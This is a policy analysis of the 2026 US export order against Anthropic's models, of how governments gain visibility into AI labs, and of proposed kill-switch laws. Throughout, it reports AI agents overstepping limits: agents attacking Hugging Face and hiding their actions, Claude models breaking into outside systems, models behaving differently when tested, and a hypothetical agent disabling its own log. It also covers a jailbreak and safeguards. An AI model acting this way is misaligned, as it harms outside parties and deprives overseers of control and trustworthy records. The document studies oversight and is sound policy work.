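Anthropic argues that the jailbreak revealed nothing special. The company tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that many weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the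 government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders and experts asked the government to lift the order. In their letter, described in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

Sacks, by contrast, said the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyberweapon. At first the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, and Lutnick's letter did not specify the danger. Rasser notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that it remains unclear whether any independent party validated Amazon's claims.

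Part of the disagreement is over what the government should have measured. Hoefer, in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), distinguishes two tests. An incremental-risk test checks whether a model gives an adversary something not already available elsewhere. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the order achieved little by this standard, because an adversary could turn to Kimi K2.7, which a letter to Anthropic could not restrict. A capability test checks only whether the dangerous ability is present. It would cover nearly every frontier model, but Hoefer takes seriously the argument that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

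The government's conduct fits neither test well. Under a capability test, Commerce should have restricted GPT-5.5 too, but Rozenshtein reported that officials had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. A jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order singled out foreigners, since an American criminal could use one just as easily.

A worry about foreign access would explain it better. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Hoefer also mentions a claim that a China-linked group had gained access to the model, but notes that it came from a single source and that Anthropic said the government had never raised it.

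The order may also have been politically motivated. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order. This does not prove retaliation, but outsiders could not rule it out because the department never published its reasons.

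### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies, to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did think this of the old safeguards, the technical case for the order is weaker.

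Lutnick described the wider terms in the letter that ended the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. Reuters saw the letter and quoted it in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

Anthropic has committed to giving selected officials early access to a new model and its safeguards when the model advances abilities that matter to national security, with Anthropic engineers on hand while the officials test. It has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, devote staff and compute to joint research, and work with competitors on a shared voluntary standard.

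The order covered two models, but it led to promises about future ones. Anthropic says that some of the commitments build on nearly two years of cooperation with the government, so the order did not produce all of them. But the company published the list on the day Commerce lifted the controls, and no statute defines the promises or sets out the consequences of breaking them.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Without an agreed scale, officials and companies had no common way to describe how bad the problem was, so they could not even argue about a particular score.

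### The staged launch of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

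OpenAI opened the models to about 20 companies on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", as Quartz (2026) reported. In public, Altman supported extensive safety testing but objected to officials choosing the customers. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that the arrangement should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

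CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a general launch for 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The official cited the executive order of 2 June, which keeps such testing voluntary.

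The restriction on GPT-5.6 stayed selective because it came before the model's public release. OpenAI only had to add 20 customers to an empty list, but Anthropic would have had to find and remove particular people from a service already open to the public. Governments will usually find it much easier to limit who uses a model before it is released.

OpenAI was legally free to refuse, though less clearly so in practice. Two weeks earlier, an order had taken a rival's best products offline in one evening, and OpenAI could not know whether refusing would bring it a similar letter. The company described the limited preview as the strongest path to broad availability in the coming weeks.

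### Two readings of the precedent

The June order showed that a government can act against a leading AI company in about a day. Jassy spoke to Bessent on a Thursday, and by Friday evening the models were offline. A Commerce spokesman later cited it as an achievement that the department had dealt with its concerns within two weeks. The case is evidence against the assumptions that governments are always too slow for AI and that the biggest companies would simply ignore them.

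The conditions were favourable, however. Anthropic is an American company that obeyed immediately, and its customers could fall back on its older models. The order also did not stop Anthropic from training new models, although barring foreign staff might have slowed its research if the ban had lasted.

Critics see the same events as a warning about how the government used its power. The department did not publish the order, and the public saw its text only after Bloomberg obtained it. Lutnick set no criteria for lifting the controls, and even when he relaxed them, he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked what evidence the department had, whether Anthropic had been able to respond to it, and who would decide when access could return. Hoefer worries that each such decision sets a precedent, until the precedents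 together work like a rule that nobody has debated.

Anthropic told prospective investors that similar government action could happen again and could damage its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington, but the legal scholar Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against allies.

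Anthropic complained that the June order lacked a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts", but it does not object to the government having the power to block frontier models. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to do this when outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

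The order was fast partly because it skipped that process. Rasser argues that a better process need not take long. An expert agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim, could then impose a temporary remedy, and would have to publish written findings within 30 days. The remedy would depend on the danger. For a narrow jailbreak, the company would have to fix the flaw and monitor use. A model that gave moderate help to attackers could stay available, but to fewer users and with closer logging. Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order.

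Rasser's scale supports different responses to the June episode depending on whose account is correct. If Anthropic's is, a fix and monitoring would have been enough, and the episode did end roughly with a fix. If Sacks's is, an emergency order might still have been right. Officials would have needed their own way to tell which account was correct, but a phone call from the head of one of Anthropic's largest business partners prompted them to act.

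## What a government can see inside AI companies

The June order began with a tip from Amazon. A government that wants to restrict one model or capability needs a steadier source of information. Officials have to know that the model exists, what it can do, how it behaves when it isn't closely monitored, and who uses it. Without this information, they can only issue orders that cover a whole company or industry.

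Nearly all of this information starts inside the companies and reaches officials through company reports, incident disclosures, employees who speak out, tests in government laboratories, and outside examiners the companies let in.

### Company reports

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The report covers dangers including misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic also showed METR a fuller private version.

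In October three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the part on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

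An official who read only the shared conclusion, "low risk", would miss how soon it could stop being true. The argument that a model is low risk because its abilities are limited gets weaker with each more capable model, and Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge Anthropic's written argument but could not search the company's systems for evidence it had overlooked. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

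A second review drew on much wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a level of AI-driven research progress that the company had chosen as a sign of approaching danger. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research in the same August report, and no law prevents a company from changing a threshold it set for itself.

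Outside review can still improve these documents. METR (2026) examined the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR then published an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the public report.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires some of this reporting. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the law separate from its main safety policy, so the state receives a different document from the one the company works from. Mowshowitz values the risk reports, which often contain facts that embarrass the companies, but doubts that any reporting rule could stop a determined company from gaming it.

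### Incidents and how late they surface

A company cannot report an incident that it has not understood. OpenAI's engineers noticed signs of the Hugging Face incident in May 2026 but did not understand them until July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. Officials would need to know about such an incident before they could use the powers to respond in the AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill from the same month.

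Reporting deadlines do little to shorten this delay because they usually start when the company discovers the incident. SB 53, for example, gives a large developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. A company with poor monitoring can therefore report an incident later and still comply.

Outsiders also greatly underestimated the incident at first, believing that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR put the number at roughly 700 over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). For that investigation, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concentrated on a single week in July,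 so a regulator can learn less from their work about why nobody understood the signs in May.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a test, for similar cases of its own. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The search missed a fourth. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The incident dated from January, and it came to light because the company was preparing material for an outsider.

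Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further cases of similar severity. No regulator could read that many transcripts. To check the result, officials would need their own automated tools and permission to run them on the company's data. Otherwise, they would have to trust a search that Anthropic designed and its own model carried out.

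METR responded to the OpenAI incident by proposing that companies log every case in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions, and that investigators study the most serious cases in depth, including why the agents acted as they did. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. A shared log would let officials see whether a failure was specific to one company or came from the way the whole industry trains its models.

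On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The paper's immediate lesson is that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more serious lesson is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control today's agents, let alone more capable ones.

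The two lessons call for different kinds of oversight. Inspectors with a good checklist could catch the next case if the cause was poor security. But if agents conceal their actions, the records inspectors rely on become less trustworthy as the agents improve.

### Employees who speak out

Some of the most useful facts are about people. A log of what an AI system did would not show that a manager had ignored a warning about it. Only insiders could have known what the New York Times reported on 29 September, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

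Several employees have resigned and made their concerns public. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September and accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned and said the companies were not nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes Robinson as arguing that rules would achieve little without a stronger safety culture.

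Statements this general are good evidence that something is wrong, but an official could do little with them because they do not identify a model to restrict or an experiment to stop. A departing employee might have to breach confidentiality to supply those details. What former employees know also goes out of date, and does so quickly at a company that trains a new model every month or two.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a way to make some of this information routinely available. Before each important decision, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, what they said and who decided. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would see a summary without the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object without being punished for it.

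### Government testing

Government laboratories can examine a model themselves. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 had acted outside the test's limits and affected real people and organisations. The institute saw this on its own equipment and published the result, so the public did not have to rely on the developer to report it.

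According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that the company puts on its general releases, and the institute had deliberately given it internet access, which is no longer the institute's standard practice. The incident is therefore evidence about how the model behaves with its safeguards off, as they often are inside the company that builds it.

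Testers can examine only the models that companies hand over, which in the United States is voluntary. A test also covers a short period and a limited set of tasks. Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that this may be more common than it believes. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

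### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators in September, as the first step of a wider plan to slow the industry. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, since rivals have no other good way to know whether a company has kept one. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

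Anthropic began giving the AI evaluator METR employee-level access on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company computers, office space, and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. If it does, METR can say publicly what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

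METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has created two lower levels, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish freely.

These terms are much better than those of the October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed. They are also separate from the terms of METR's eleven-week study of the speed-up in Anthropic's research. Anthropic heavily redacted that study. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving competitors a roadmap. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public, but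 a weaker one for keeping it from officials bound to secrecy, and a government could require companies to show those officials what METR saw.

Mowshowitz welcomed the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI but wrote that the companies were not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they had described, because they had intellectual property to protect and found the arrangement expensive and inconvenient. This is one commentator's account, but any company whose main advantage is its research methods will face the same conflict. Evaluators need to know how a company trains its models to judge how the next one is likely to develop, and those training details are the most commercially sensitive.

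Even with full access, a review team can be too small for the work. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell expected the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed.

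The evaluators are also not fully independent. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it relies on free use of AI companies' models for research and engineering. It also needs the companies' cooperation to see anything, so it could lose access after a critical report.

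### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which also trains its own models, was not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

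1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
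4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord covers training, where the OpenAI incident partly took place, and it adds four companies to the two that had already promised to admit evaluators. But no one outside a company gains the power to stop its models. If an external auditor concludes that a model is dangerous, the auditor reports to the company's directors. The directors can overrule the managers, but they also have a duty to the company's business, and no public official has a role in the process.

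The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories left open whether governments might later turn the measures into law. Amodei called the pact only "a start", while David Sacks, who now advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

### Inspectors with public authority

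The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs a state version of embedded oversight by stationing its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. Its regulations require the plant's operator to give them office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, which is close to what Anthropic promised METR. The two arrangements differ in who employs the inspectors, whether the operator can send them away, and what happens if they find something serious.

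| Examiner | Who chooses the examiner | What guarantees access | Who outside the company can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company | Company policy | Nobody under this arrangement |
| External auditor under the accord | The company | A voluntary pledge | Nobody under this arrangement |
| US bank supervisors | The government | Law | The supervisory agency |
| Nuclear resident inspectors | The government | Law | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |

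The nuclear model would be harder to copy than it looks in the table. Reactors change slowly and engineers agree on what a safe reading looks like, whereas AI companies change their systems every few weeks and there is no agreed measure of whether a model is safe. Governments would also need inspectors with the same rare skills as METR's staff, and more of them than METR has.

Voluntary access may still be a reasonable start. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervision began as an agreement among banks, and that legislators made it binding only later. With AI, legislators may have less time to make access binding.

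### Models that never leave the company

These channels work worst for models that a company uses only internally. Once a company releases a model, thousands of outsiders look for its faults. Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Claude Fable 5 within days, and security experts could then argue in public about how serious it was. An internal model has no outside users, and a government that ties its tests to product launches will not test it.

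Outsiders therefore tend to learn about internal models late or by accident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company used only internally and ran with reduced safeguards. The public learned of the model's behaviour because it had harmed another company. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's own network, OpenAI could have decided whether to tell anyone.

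Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased model, but the information was soon out of date. The report described the company's position on 15 July, when its most capable system was an internal model codenamed Model 2. METR published its review of the research section 113 days later, on 5 November. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer internal models, according to The Indian Express. Employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they were without AI, roughly double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Those figures come from informal polls and interviews and may be far too high, but they suggest that internal models are doing much of the work that could lead to a takeoff.

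Outsiders can also misjudge how fast AI is progressing because they don't see unreleased models. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The sustained acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included. A legislature that waited for public models to show a takeoff could therefore miss the acceleration.

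Caution about releases can lengthen the time before outsiders see what a model can do. Amodei has said that Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February but did not make one generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. The delay protected the public from misuse, but for months only the company and a limited group of partners knew from experience what the models could do.

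Few rules govern how AI companies use their own models internally. Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies, complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal use. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Chip monitoring could one day reveal a large training run in progress, but not what the resulting model could do or what work the company had given it.

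Seeing how companies use AI internally requires someone with inside access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. It covered four weeks, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily.

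## Legal powers to limit or stop an AI system

An official who learns that a model is dangerous still needs legal authority to order it stopped. In December 2026 the United States had no federal statute written for that purpose, so the officials who acted against Anthropic in June relied on export law. Members of Congress, California's governor and Anthropic itself have since proposed replacements. The proposals differ in which systems they cover, what triggers the power, who decides to use it, what that person may order, who reviews the order and what penalty a company faces for ignoring it.

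### Powers already in force

The Commerce Department still has the export powers it used in June. Rozenshtein's main objection to them, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), is that they give the government enormous power over frontier AI but no standard for using it. The government can also stop using a company's products. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). This costs the company money but doesn't stop anyone else from using its models.

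Executive Order 14409, issued in June, keeps government testing voluntary and adds no power to stop a model. Developers may share a model with the government for security tests up to 30 days before release, MeriTalk reported.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the electricity fast enough to stop a system that had escaped its operator. If the company refused to act, the realistic option would be to go to court.

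The European Union has the clearest standing power. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as keeping it from reaching new customers, and recalling one as taking back or disabling the systems customers already have.

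The article uses the word "request", but a provider that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Before making a request, the Commission can demand documents and examine the model itself, if necessary through its source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a danger.

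These powers have two large gaps. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble indicates that a model used purely for internal work usually falls outside it too. The Commission therefore has little power over the internal models that speed up AI research. Article 93 also sets out no emergency procedure, so it provides nothing as fast as the June order. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

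Britain has no dedicated power either. Its Export Control Act 2002 does not mention AI but could cover some AI as technology with both civilian and military uses, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. One MP has proposed amending forthcoming legislation to deal with AI that escapes human control.

California's SB 53 covers reporting and publication, with civil penalties for companies that break it, but it gives the state no power over the model itself. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that SB 53 dropped that requirement.

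| | US export controls | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Models that Commerce treats as controlled technology | General-purpose models on the EU market | Frontier models, with more duties for large developers |
| Trigger | A national security risk from foreign access | Breach of a duty, or serious concern about a wide-scale risk | Failure to publish or report |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | European Commission | Attorney General, through the courts |
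| Possible orders | A licence requirement | Fix, restrict, withdraw or recall | None against the model |
| Review | Courts, though none has ruled on its use for AI models | EU Court of Justice | State courts |
| Penalty | Civil and criminal | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Civil |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. US House of Representatives records list the bill as H.R. 9917. It had stalled by September, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).

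The bill covers an AI system only if its development used more than $100 million of compute at US cloud prices, the company offers it to outsiders through an online service or similar channel, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

These conditions exclude some of the systems that worry people most. The bill would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, because it has no outside customers, even though an internal model was the main cause of the Hugging Face incident. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the bill would also exclude new models at first. A model launched in June would have no earnings from the year before, so it would not be covered until at least January. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close these gaps, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions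 within 90 days and every year after that.

The Secretary can issue an emergency order after any of four kinds of incident, as long as it happens outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
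- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

Only the item about deaths and damage requires actual harm, so officials could act on early signs of trouble. But the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", so a warning from evaluators that a model could help build a biological weapon would not be enough. The flaw behind the June order would probably not qualify either, since Amazon's researchers found it through testing and the main danger came from human users. The bill would therefore not replace the power that the government used in June.

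It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the incident that prompted it. Anadolu Agency pointed out that OpenAI's models broke out during an evaluation, and the bill excludes structured testing. But the bill defines red-teaming, its main example of such testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so government lawyers could argue that the exclusion ended when the models got out.

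Homeland Security would act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate and could be as narrow as blocking one account or pattern of use.

When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider whether to require companies to keep a fallback service, and the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill itself does not require a fallback, so a hospital that depended on a suspended model might have no substitute.

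The bill also sets no end date for an order and does not explain what a company must show to have it lifted.

### A hypothetical incident

This hypothetical incident assumes that the bill has become law and its rules are in place. A company earns $3 billion a year from one model, which hospitals use to draft letters and freight firms use to run their schedules.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent at a freight firm switches off the log of its own actions on 1 March because logging slows it down. Nobody is hurt. The AI company's engineers notice on 3 March, and the company has 15 days from then to report the incident. It reports on 18 March, the last permitted day and 17 days after the agent switched off the log. That is nearly three times as long as the real attack on Hugging Face lasted.

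The incident qualifies because the agent hid its actions from a monitoring system. At noon on 20 March the Secretary orders the company to suspend agents that have permission to change their own logs. A total shutdown would be hard to defend as proportionate, since the hospitals' letters were unrelated to the problem.

The company must comply as soon as practicable. It must also preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify affected customers where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. Officials must then verify this. The Secretary must report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

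The company has until noon on 22 March to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If it asks on 21 March, the Secretary has until 26 March to answer, and no answer by then counts as a refusal. The company also has until 19 May to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

If the company ignored the order for ten days, it could be fined up to $200 million, or $20 million a day. The model brings in about $82 million over the same period, so obeying is cheaper even if the order covers the whole model. Other violations, such as filing a report late, carry fines of up to $2 million a day.

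A bigger company whose model earns more than $7.3 billion a year, or over $20 million a day, would lose more by shutting the model down than by paying the fine. The government would then have to rely on the Attorney General, who can ask a court to make the company comply.

### Rival federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu and Moran's bill. It is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary act before anything has gone wrong, provided there is a written finding that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident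 must involve a weapon, autonomous criminal conduct or escape from the developer's control.

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release. This is the broadest of the federal emergency powers, and it would include the unreleased models that Lieu and Moran's bill does not cover.

The FRONTIER Act also puts tighter limits on the official. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing a final order requires a new finding. Every order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. At a hearing, the Secretary, not the company, has to justify the order. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations are crimes.

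The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold and outside the bill's coverage.

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

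According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. No other part of the government could suspend these activities. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

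Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not use this power against a model likely to kill only a few people. That is a fair reading, and the FRONTIER Act has almost the same threshold. Charlie Bullock, co-author of *Radical Optionality*, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an interest in the result. Under its draft, the Commerce Secretary could not repeat the June order without first persuading a judge.

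The federal proposals could conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress also passed the AI Kill Switch Act, a company facing an order from Homeland Security could argue that only Commerce had the authority to issue it.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced and Anthropic's draft would both override parts of state laws such as SB 53. A revised FRONTIER Act reportedly sets a federal minimum that states can exceed, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The SAFE AI Act, which three other House members outlined on 19 November, would also let states go further. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

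### California's recommendations

Newsom returned to the idea of a shutdown power after the summer's hacking incidents. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend new rules, including rules on a kill switch, and to speed up the implementation of two laws he had recently signed. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

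The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom presented on 18 November, proposes that state officials be able to halt a model if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state's emergency office would investigate after every order and update its guidance.

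Companies would also have to prove in advance that they can shut their models down. They would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, though SB 53 already requires a report to law enforcement within 24 hours when a threat is imminent. The state might assign evaluators to companies instead of letting them choose their own, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported.

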